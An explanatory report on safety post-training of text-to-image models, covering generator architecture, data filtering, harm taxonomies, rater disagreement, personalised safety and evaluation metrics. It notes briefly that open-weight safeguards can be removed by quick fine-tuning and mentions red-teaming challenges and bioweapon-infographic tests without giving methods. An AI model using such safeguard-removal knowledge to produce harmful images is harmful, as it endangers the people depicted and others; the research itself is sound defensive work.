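# Safety Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models Against Harmful Generation

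## How text-to-image systems work and where safety can be added

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E series and its successors inside ChatGPT, the Stable Diffusion models, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web, which contains pornography, gore, hate symbols and pictures of abuse. A model trained on such material can generate similar images, sometimes for people who did not ask for them. Developers respond by removing some of the material before training, placing checks around the finished system, and training the finished model further to avoid harmful images (safety post-training).

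How well these safety measures work depends on who holds the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. OpenAI keeps the weights of its image models on its own servers, so those models are closed. Stable Diffusion and several FLUX models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, run them on their own computer and alter them. Most published safety research uses open models, above all Stable Diffusion versions from 2022 and 2023, because researchers can examine and modify them. The results may not apply to the closed systems that most people use.

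### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2 are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. One sample prompt in the model card for *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, describes a close-up photograph of a hermit crab using a soda can as its shell. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) lists the three building blocks of such a system: a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder.

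First, the text encoder breaks the prompt into tokens (words and pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers that capture what the words mean and how they relate. Early Stable Diffusion models use an encoder named CLIP, which accepts only 77 tokens, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025). The full hermit-crab prompt, with its colour codes for the can, would exceed that limit.

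Next the system generates a grid of random numbers. The grid is smaller than the final picture because the denoising happens in a compressed "latent" space, an approach that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced to reduce computation. The usual compression is eightfold along each side, so a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture starts as a 128-by-128 grid.

The model then removes the noise in steps. The sample code for the hermit crab uses 50 steps and gives 28 as a reasonable compromise. At each step, the network receives the noisy grid and the encoded prompt, estimates the noise, and removes part of it. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters through cross-attention, which links each region of the picture to the words that matter there. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), the attention for "cat" and for "bird" falls where each animal appears. After the last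 step, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the cleaned grid into pixels, producing the picture of the crab.

Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. At each step, the system compares the network's noise estimate with the prompt to its estimate without the prompt, then pushes the result further in the direction of the difference. The guidance scale, 4 in the hermit-crab example, sets how hard it pushes. A higher value makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less.

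The network acquires its skill through a simple exercise. Training takes a picture with its caption, adds a random amount of noise, and has the network estimate the noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, a method for safety post-training, write the loss as the size of the error in that estimate. Most implementations square it, as in the version that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives:

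L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, p)‖²

Here ε is the noise that training added, xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, p is the caption, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make L small on average over the whole dataset. FLUX.2 uses a related method, rectified flow, in which the network instead learns the direction between noise and picture. The formula for L gives every captioned picture the same weight, whatever it shows, so the network gets better at generating killings as well as beaches if the dataset contains both.

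### Generators built into a language model

Today's chatbots have moved away from this design. In 2023, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the language model GPT-4 handled the conversation with the user and wrote a prompt for DALL·E 3, a separate image model. In March 2025, OpenAI replaced that pairing with image generation built into GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, as a language model does with text.

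OpenAI has not published the full architecture of 4o image generation. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard on which a transformer passes its result to a diffusion stage. The newsletter Interconnects guessed at a similar design, in which an autoregressive pass produces a rough image and a diffusion model finishes it, starting from that image instead of from pure noise. Interconnects also argued that putting a single model in control makes behaviour easier to shape, because problems such as content violations had been hard to trace when one model rewrote the prompt and another drew the picture.

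Newer systems can also do more before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that first reasons about the request and searches the web. OpenAI trained this mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones.

Editing is probably the larger change for safety. A user uploads a photo and asks for an altered version, and the model takes the photo as input along with the text and the earlier conversation. Editing is not limited to chatbots (FLUX.2 accepts one or several reference images). An instruction to change someone's clothes may be innocent for a shop's catalogue but abusive for a picture of a classmate, so a safety check has to consider the text and the photo together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt among its safeguards.

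### Fine-tuning, LoRA and preference pairs

Fine-tuning means taking a finished model and training it some more, usually on a small and carefully chosen set of examples. It costs a tiny fraction of the original training, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it cheaper still. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W of size d × d, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and uses

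W′ = W + BA

in place of W. With d = 3,000 and r = 16, that means 96,000 trainable numbers where full fine-tuning would have nine million. A LoRA can travel as a small separate file, for the user to load or leave out. A developer can also merge it permanently into the weights, which, Liu and colleagues point out, makes a safety LoRA harder to reverse.

Such training can use ordinary captioned pictures or preference pairs, which consist of two images for the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Pairs usually record which image people liked better, but Liu and colleagues mark the safer image as preferred. For a prompt that describes a violent scene, the preferred image shows a similar scene without the violence, and the rejected image shows the scene as described. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the likelihood of the preferred image relative to the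 rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

### Five places to add safety

A developer or operator can intervene at five points between collecting the training data and showing the user a picture. Research papers group these points differently, and some leave out checks on the request or treat all filters as one family. The division below separates measures that different people control.

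| Point | Typical measure | Who controls it | Can someone holding the weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave harmful pictures out | The developer | Filtering itself is done and past, but further training can supply what it left out |
| Model weights | Safety post-training, concept erasure | The developer, then anyone who alters a copy | Often, through further training; the effort varies |
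| Generation process | Steer the denoising away from unsafe content | Whoever runs the generation code | Yes, by running the model without it |
| Request | Prompt filter, refusal by a chat model, check on uploaded photos | Whoever operates the service | Yes |
| Finished image | Output classifier | Whoever operates the service | Yes |

At a closed provider, one company controls all five places in the table where safety can be added. OpenAI filters the training data of its 2026 image models with safety classifiers, has a language model check each request against policy before generation, and runs a separate monitoring model over every input and every finished image. Users can only submit requests and see what the system returns. The thinking mode makes the table's rows slightly less distinct, because a model that has learned to redirect a bad request performs the function of a request check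 itself.

Steering during generation is the least familiar of the five approaches. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the system predicts at each step roughly what the finished picture will look like, scores that prediction for safety, and adjusts the encoded prompt accordingly. Because the method doesn't change the model's weights, it is easy to add to an existing generator and just as easy to leave out.

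When weights are open, the safeguards in the last three rows depend on the deployer's cooperation. The licence for *FLUX.2 [dev]* requires deployers to use filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs includes filters in the download and may contact known deployers at random to check compliance, but these measures are hard to enforce against someone running the model on a home computer. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can modify its models, run them without safeguards, and keep their copies if a flaw is found after release. An open-weight developer therefore has to build its technical safeguards mostly into the data and the weights. Black Forest Labs expects its post-training to increase the skill, data and computing power needed for abuse, but its published evaluation did not measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning by others.

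Creţu and colleagues propose that an open-weight model would be secure if adapting it to produce forbidden content took about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Current models fall far short of this standard, since existing methods can adapt them in less than an hour on modest hardware. For a closed model, the relevant measure is how many attempts a user needs to produce a harmful image. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 5%, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one harmful image. Whether the provider notices and stops a user who keeps trying therefore matters as much as the success rate.

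### Why filtering the training data is not enough

If a model draws what it has seen, the obvious remedy is to remove harmful images from its training data. OpenAI did this in 2022, and *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how. Staff specified categories of violent and sexual images, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples of each, trained classifiers on them, and improved the classifiers by having people label difficult cases. They set the thresholds to catch nearly all harmful images and accepted many false positives, because they reasoned that a model can learn a missing subject later but does not easily forget one. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, most of it harmless.

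OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content on request, but it drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", whereas the unfiltered version had favoured men less strongly. The filters had removed 14% of captions containing "woman" and 6% of those containing "man", perhaps because the web more often shows women in sexualised settings. OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer.

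Larger datasets are harder to clean. LAION-5B, an open collection of 5.8 billion links to captioned web images, supplied training data for Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that made it, had filtered it before release, but in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) found many hundreds of instances of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it. LAION withdrew the dataset and worked with child-protection organisations to compare it against more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough at web scale (LAION, 2024). Fingerprints are more reliable than classifiers, but they can only find material that someone has already identified.

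Although two thousand links among billions is a very small share, the problem remains because a generator can combine things it has only seen separately, such as a hermit crab and a soda can. Creţu and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to depict children and has separately learned adult sexual content may therefore be able to combine the two without having seen a single abuse image. Removing the abuse images is then not enough, and the developer has to remove either all images of children or all adult sexual content from the training data.

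Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data prevents a model from generating harmful images of them. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children. The best found 93.9% of them in a labelled sample but wrongly flagged 35.0% of the pictures without a child. For a dataset of 34 million images, they estimated that the filter practical for them to run would miss about 519,000 pictures of children. They then trained Stable Diffusion-type models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and tried to generate a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for the forbidden image. The filtered models still produced it with high probability within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older. Even after perfect filtering, further training could teach a model to generate children. They concluded that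 filtering gives limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

These were small models, and glasses are an imperfect stand-in for sexual content. Filtering probably would not work better at larger scale, though, because a filter with the same detection rate misses more unwanted pictures in a larger dataset. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when the prompt said "woman". An OpenAI team tried a more drastic filter that removed all pictures of people from a training set. Afterwards, the team could not get the model to draw any person, which few users would accept in a general-purpose generator.

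Developers also filter data before training, which makes mistakes hard to correct later. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed the training images that a classifier scored as most explicit, but researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures. Correcting this at the source means filtering the data and training again. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that this takes more than 150,000 hours of computing on A100 processors for Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning the existing model takes far less computing.

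## What counts as a harmful image

Filters, preference pairs and safety tests all require someone to decide which images are harmful. The law settles some cases, such as child sexual abuse material. For most other images, developers and researchers decide for themselves, usually with a short definition and a list of categories.

### A borrowed definition and seven categories

Much of the research uses a definition that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues adopted in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), their paper on steering Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content. They count an image as inappropriate if it, "viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". The wording comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018), a questionnaire in which the makers of a dataset describe its contents. The phrase appears in a question about whether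 the dataset contains such material, and anyone who answers yes has to explain why. The sample answer, for a collection of movie reviews, mentions that some reviews may contain moderately offensive language.

That question is sensible for a dataset but very broad as a rule for what a generator must not draw, since a photograph of a spider can cause anxiety and most political cartoons insult someone. Schramowski and colleagues therefore narrowed the definition to images of tangible acts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They noted that OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E reflected the same definition. They warned that the seven categories are incomplete, differ between cultures and change over time.

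Later researchers mostly kept both the list and the warning. *SteerDiff* (Zhang, He and Chen, 2024), another steering method, repeats the definition and the seven categories almost word for word. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to ten by adding propaganda, political content and infringement of intellectual property. A shared list makes results easier to compare, but detectors and training sets built on it tend to have the same gaps.

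Companies use their own lists. Midjourney, which runs a commercial image generator, blocks certain words and phrases. According to Zhang and colleagues, its blacklist covers violence, hate speech, explicit sexual content, illegal activity and other material the company considers inappropriate. OpenAI reports its September 2026 test results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 under nine headings. The table matches these by name to the seven research categories, and the matches are approximate.

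| Seven research categories | OpenAI's headings, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hate | Hate; extremism |
| Harassment | Abuse |
| Violence | Violence and gore |
| Self-harm | Self-harm |
| Sexual content | Sexual |
| Shocking images | No heading of its own |
| Illegal activity | Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing |
| No equivalent | Political |
| No equivalent | Other, including religious figures, religious satire and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people |

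The last two rows probably reflect the concerns of a company with millions of users. A compromising picture of a real person may be harmful even if the same picture of an invented person would be unobjectionable, because the harm depends on identity and consent.

Two lists can also use the same heading but define it differently. For example, Schramowski and colleagues counted a picture as sexually inappropriate only if it showed exposed genitalia. A provider that also counted other provocative images would report a much higher rate for the same pictures.

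### Where a list of categories breaks down

Whether a picture of a knife is harmful depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether it shows cooking or an assault. Sometimes even the whole scene is not enough to decide. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments that raters left on AI-generated pictures in a study by Google researchers. One picture came from a prompt for a sleeping man with red paint over him. Raters marked it as violent 28 times and as not harmful four times, and several commented that people would see blood if they did not have the description. The person who typed the prompt knows it is paint, but someone who is sent the picture does not. A check of the prompt alone and a check of the picture alone could reasonably reach opposite verdicts.

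Other comments in the study did not fit the form's categories. A picture of a secretary sitting on a table received 19 marks for sexual content and 18 for stereotyping. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times, often about pictures they had marked as not harmful. Distorted faces, a common fault of image models, frightened people but fit none of the categories. The comments overrepresent raters who wrote many of them, since a third of the raters wrote none and one in seven wrote more than 20.

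Art and medicine raise a different problem, because the same content serves a legitimate purpose. Schramowski and colleagues observed that the weakest setting of their method may leave nudity in an oil painting, which an adult artist may find acceptable but a child's parents may not. Lei and colleagues give the example of a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy that a generic filter might flag as explicit. An exemption for news photographs does not carry over easily to generated images. The violence in a photograph of police beating a protester can be justified because the photograph records what happened, but a generated picture of the same scene records no real event and could be mistaken for evidence.

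An image can be hateful even when each thing in it is harmless on its own. For example, a picture that combines a religious group with a weapon may repeat an old slander. Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *TIDIER*, argue that most defences miss such pictures because they look for a single unsafe word or a general "unsafe" direction inside the model. They built a graph that links 49 concepts, mostly groups that hate speech targets, to known slurs, coded terms and 31 patterns that each join a group to an action or object. They wrote seven of the patterns by hand from the literature on stereotypes and extracted the other 24 from collections of hate speech.

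They then tested how well hateful prompts could be detected, using 400 prompts that were explicitly harmful, 400 that were harmful only by implication or combination, and 200 that were harmless. Matching words alone achieved an F1 score of 0.91 on explicit hate but only 0.41 on implicit hate. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that truly violate, and 1 is perfect.) Adding the patterns raised the implicit score to 0.79 and left the explicit score unchanged. A further test showed that the harm lay mostly in the relation between group and object. When the team repaired prompts by changing only the group's name, 76% of the hateful combinations survived, compared with 8% when they replaced the whole relation.

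This approach finds only the stereotypes that somebody has already written down. Removing half of the slur and pattern entries lowered the full system's score on implicit hate from 0.81 to 0.58. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues acknowledge that the sources and annotators were also mostly English-language. An alternative is to have a language model rewrite every suspicious prompt. The rewriter they tested reduced measured toxicity the most, but it kept the group's identity in only 18% of the harmless prompts, so minorities would largely disappear from the pictures.

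**Harm in the information.** A diagram can be dangerous without showing anything unpleasant. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test in which staff prompted the model for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biological toxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and judged that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice do so. None of the seven research categories fits these images well. "Illegal activity" comes closest, but it fits poorly because a labelled diagram does not show anyone doing anything illegal.

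OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had high capability in biology, the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, applied it to every input and output, and tested the monitoring model on 772 such images. It reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems but did not give the figures.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI instead adapted question sets designed for language models. The image model had to draw a picture showing its working and a final answer, and graders marked the answer. Neither of the two models in the release crossed the company's High threshold for biology, but OpenAI kept the precautions. This does not overturn the earlier result, because answering test questions inside a picture is a different skill from producing usable instructions. OpenAI also has not said how many infographics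 the expert saw or how many were accurate.

### How much people disagree

People disagree about how harmful an image is even when the category is clear and they have the full context. The best evidence comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), the Google study that supplied the comments above. It recruited 637 raters online, with similar numbers from each of 30 groups that combined two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 prompt-image pairs and scored each on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found it and then for how harmful they thought others would find it. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which participants tried to make text-to-image models produce unsafe images.

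Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The figure probably exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary pictures, because the team deliberately favoured pairs on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had disagreed.

An earlier report on the study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), gives each group's average score on a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

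| Raters | Harmful to you? | Harmful to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino and Latina | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Generation Z (18 to 27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Millennials (28 to 43) | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Generation X (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Gender and ethnicity make a modest difference to how people score images, and age alone makes almost none. Rastogi and colleagues (2025) estimated a 0.55 chance that a woman gives a higher score than a man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure is 0.57 for Black and White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations. Combinations of traits matter more than single ones. Young Black raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for women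 as a whole was 1.04. Most of the disagreement is therefore between individuals, and a person's gender or age is a poor predictor of what they will object to.

Modest differences between groups of raters can still change the verdict on a borderline picture, because companies often rely on only three to five raters. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 pairs, out of 450 in the bias category, that panels of the remaining raters passed. In each category, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that panels of men passed.

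The trained policy raters and two automatic classifiers all rated 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%) as safe, compared with 38% of the sexually explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones. The diverse raters considered many of those bias pairs harmful. The 2024 report by Rastogi and colleagues found the reverse for violence, where the policy raters called many pictures unsafe that the diverse raters did not find harmful. The researchers had no demographic data on the policy raters, so the gap may come from their training, their backgrounds or both.

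**Differences between cultures.** Comparing ethnic groups on one recruitment platform is a poor substitute for comparing people in different countries. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every generated picture of their country but flagged none as demeaning. Ugandan evaluators thought that stereotypes could harm their country's tourism, while the Swiss thought the opposite. Judgments can also differ within a country. The only Swiss German among the Swiss evaluators consistently marked down pictures that showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss. The researchers suggest that demographic differences between participants may explain some of the contrast between countries, so these results are better read as examples than as measurements of national opinion.

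Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, studied scenes that seem ordinary in most of the world but carry an insult, a political code or a religious offence in one region. They wrote 10,709 prompts for such scenes across six regions, each based on at least two documented sources and confirmed by a native speaker from the region. A language model then scored each described scene from 0 to 10 for harm, once in the role of an expert on the region and once with no cultural role. The scores averaged 7.74 in the expert role and 6.92 without it. On 2,648 control prompts whose harm anyone could recognise, the two scores were practically the same.

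Jang and colleagues tested whether the regional judges scored higher only because their instructions told them to look for hidden meanings. They gave the East Asian judge background knowledge about Europe and kept everything else the same. Its average score fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 it gave with no regional knowledge, so the knowledge itself seems to matter. Seven of eight other language models also showed a larger gap on the cultural prompts than on the controls, although the size of the gap varied a good deal. These judges are simulations, and every prompt was in English. In a sample of the cultural prompts, 96.3% got past both the text and the image filters of five generation systems.

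### One standard or many

Users can learn a single fixed standard, providers can test against it, and outsiders can use it to compare systems. It also protects people who never use the generator, such as the person depicted in a harassing picture, regardless of what the user tolerates. But somebody has to set the standard. The Google study suggests that a handful of policy raters would approve much of what other people consider biased, while the standard would deny the medical teacher pictures that harm no one. Averaging more opinions does not solve the problem, because a majority vote hides objections that only a minority holds.

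Schramowski and colleagues offered a simple alternative, with four strengths of safety steering from weak to maximum, because a professional artist and a four-year-old have different needs. Lei and colleagues go much further with Personalized Safety Alignment, which adjusts one model to each user. They built a dataset, Sage, with 44,100 preference pairs and 1,000 simulated users. They sampled each user's age, gender, religion, mental health and physical health, then used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to infer which content that user would want banned.

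Lei and colleagues treat seven categories as a matter of personal taste: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. They exclude illegal content, political content and intellectual property infringement from the personalised training because they want these suppressed for everyone. The safe picture in each training pair is normally the preferred one, as in other safety training, but the unsafe picture is preferred if the prompt includes a concept the user allows. A small added module feeds a numerical summary of the user into the model's cross-attention, alongside the prompt.

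Lei and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on SDXL, a larger model from 2023. On Sage prompts, automatic detectors labelled 58.0% of the original SDXL's pictures unsafe. With the method, the share was 39.0% under the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% under the strictest. Pictures stayed within the individual user's limits 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, a uniformly safety-trained model with prompts rewritten for each user. GPT-4.1-mini both generated the preferences and judged compliance, although Lei and colleagues report good agreement between its judgments and those of human experts.

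Nearly a third of the pictures still broke the user's limits, which is a lot for a parent relying on those limits. The simulated users may also be more predictable than real people, whose preferences are often inconsistent and change over time, as Lei and colleagues concede. They add that personal settings could put people in visual echo chambers, and that a system that guesses someone's limits from demographic data could stereotype them.

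Asking people what they want to avoid works better than inferring it from their age or religion, and it does not require a record of their mental health. In the paper's own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version given only the user's demographic profile respected the user's limits 38.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a version given only the list of banned and allowed categories. A version given both respected them 64.3% of the time. The weak differences between groups in the Google study also support asking people directly.

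A more basic objection is that some categories should not be left to personal choice. It makes sense to let users decide about gore, since they are the ones a gory picture would upset. But a user who tolerates harassment is usually not its target. Sage still lists harassment and hate among the subjective categories, and its training rewards the harmful picture for users who allow them. Lei and colleagues do call for a universal floor that no user can switch off, with CSAM as their example. That floor should arguably also include whatever mainly injures other people, leaving nudity in art, medical detail and fictional violence to the user.

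### From matching categories to judging outcomes

OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it had shifted from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to evaluating the real risk of a harmful output. It repeated this in September and added that it had studied how harms appear in actual use. An evaluator presumably now judges what harm the finished picture could do, rather than whether the request or picture falls into a forbidden category. A battle scene for a history lesson could then pass despite its violence, and an accurate diagram for making a toxin would fail despite looking harmless.

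The September test results give some reason to separate the topic of a request from the harm of the result, because the topic predicted the outcome poorly in some categories and fairly well in others. OpenAI wrote prompts specifically to produce violations in each category. With the main ChatGPT Images 2.5 model, 90.4% of the political prompts and 87.7% of the hate prompts still produced an image that OpenAI's automated evaluation classified as safe. For sexual prompts the share was only 10.4%, and the system blocked nearly all the rest.

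Judging outcomes requires predicting what people will do with a picture, which is harder to check than whether the picture matches a list. OpenAI has not published the criteria its evaluators use or examples of cases they decided differently because of the change. Its published tests still count policy violations, and it still reports the September results by category, so an outsider cannot yet tell how much difference the new approach has made.

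## Measuring how often a generator produces harmful images

Researchers usually measure a generator's safety by choosing a set of test prompts, generating one or more images for each, judging which images are harmful, and reporting the harmful share. The result depends heavily on how they carry out each step. In the tests described below, the harmful share for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranges from 25% to 79%.

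### Test prompts

A common choice is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues released with their steering method. They took 26 keywords and phrases that describe their seven categories and searched for each on Lexica, a website that collects real users' Stable Diffusion prompts and the resulting pictures. They kept the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each keyword and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts.

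Lexica matches search words to images, not to prompts, so many I2P prompts look innocent. Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5% of I2P prompts as toxic. I2P therefore mostly measures how often a model produces harmful images without an explicit request, and is less informative about explicit requests.

Unsafe Diffusion, a prompt set that Qu and colleagues published in 2023, is smaller. Liu and colleagues used 932 human-written prompts from it in five categories, but *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports only 434 in the set. The two teams probably used different parts of the collection, so scores that two papers report on Unsafe Diffusion may be based on different prompts.

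Zhang and colleagues built a set of prompts that request harmful content more clearly. They drew 14 subcategories from the usage policies of seven platforms and companies, adding logos, cartoon characters and political figures to the usual subjects. They gathered 12,251 prompts, used language models to rewrite them for clarity, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, inspected the images, and discarded every prompt that had not produced the intended content, which left 6,432 prompts.

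The team compared the prompt sets by running each on the same eight open models, with one image per prompt. They used the same automatic detectors throughout and included only the categories that the sets share. The detectors flagged 32.0% of the images from I2P, 45.5% from Unsafe Diffusion and 74.1% from T2I-RiskyPrompt. A reported share of harmful images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt set was used.

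Keeping only prompts that produce harmful images makes a test more efficient, but it also raises the measured rate. Another benchmark, Six-CD, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generated images are unsafe, according to *InGuard* (2026), a paper on built-in safeguards for generators. Selection may also put the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average rate on T2I-RiskyPrompt, at 92.3%, perhaps partly because it was among the models used to choose the prompts. But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because HiDream, a recent model not used in the filtering, came second at 90.3%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be riskier because they follow harmful instructions more accurately.

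### Who judges the images

Generating ten images per prompt, as Schramowski and colleagues did, produces 47,030 images for I2P alone. Few teams can pay people to review that many, so most use automatic detectors. They usually combine NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, with Q16, which detects a much broader range of disturbing content, and count an image as unsafe if either detector flags it. Q16 is named after the question in *Datasheets for Datasets* that gave the field its definition of inappropriate images.

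The two kinds of detector complement each other. Zhang and colleagues tested Q16 and a different nudity detector on images that people had confirmed as risky. Q16 caught 94.8% of the terrifying images but only 10.5% of the explicit pornography. The nudity detector caught 97.8% of the pornography but only 1.9% of the terrifying images. Both missed almost every copyrighted logo, which neither was built to find.

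LlavaGuard, a newer judge, is a language model that can also read images and checks each one against a written safety policy. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026), a study of safer text encoders, generated five images for each I2P prompt and judged them with NudeNet and Q16 together, and separately with LlavaGuard.

| Images from I2P prompts | Unsafe according to NudeNet and Q16 | Unsafe according to LlavaGuard |
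|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, all categories | 38.1% | 24.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, hate | 40.5% | 16.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, sexual | 24.1% | 44.7% |
| SDXL, all categories | 33.6% | 33.4% |

Which model appears safer depends on the classifier used to judge the images. NudeNet and Q16 flag fewer harmful images from SDXL than from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but LlavaGuard flags more. The gap on sexual prompts is probably because LlavaGuard's policy defines sexual content more broadly.

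A language model judges images more reliably when the prompt specifies what to look for. Zhang and colleagues recorded which visual element made each of their test images risky, and asked a small model whether that element was present. It caught 91.8% of the risky images, compared with 71.0% when it received only a general definition of the category. These figures cover risky images only, so a judge that flagged everything would score 100%. The method also works only for prompts annotated in advance, and it can miss harm that nobody expected.

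OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Images 2.0 with a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The model judged each image ten times at a high reasoning setting, and OpenAI used the consensus as the result. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation, such as a borderline image passing one time and failing the next. It does not correct errors the model makes every time, such as failing to recognise a regional insult.

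### Rates and quality scores

The standard measure is the inappropriate probability (IP), the number of flagged images divided by the number generated. Schramowski and colleagues measured an IP of 0.39 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, ranging from 0.34 for harassment and illegal activity to 0.52 for shocking images. The average hides large differences between prompts. The team estimated that among 25 I2P prompts, at least one can be expected to produce inappropriate images 96% of the time.

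Zhang and colleagues generate two images per prompt and count the prompt if either one is risky, which gives a higher number for the same model than counting individual images. If each image independently has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the IP is 0.30, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The 79% figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from counting prompts this way.

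The attack success rate is the fraction of deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard that produce a harmful image. Papers differ on what they count as an attempt. The chance of at least one success grows with every try, so two rates are comparable only if both tests allowed the same number of tries per attempt.

A model can also have a low IP because it no longer draws anything recognisable. Liu and colleagues applied UCE, a concept-erasure method, to 723 harmful concepts at once. The IP on their own test prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.02, but the model no longer drew what harmless prompts described. Safety papers therefore usually report two quality scores alongside the IP, both measured on harmless captions.

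The first is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the FID measures how far apart the two sets lie:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the lists of numbers averaged over the real and generated pictures, Σᵣ and Σ_g describe how the numbers vary together within each set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. The collapsed model's FID was 245, compared with 70 for the original.

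CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, with higher scores indicating a better match. The CLIP model turns the image and the prompt into lists of numbers (vectors), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100 or a similar constant. The collapsed model scored 3.1 and the original scored 33.5.

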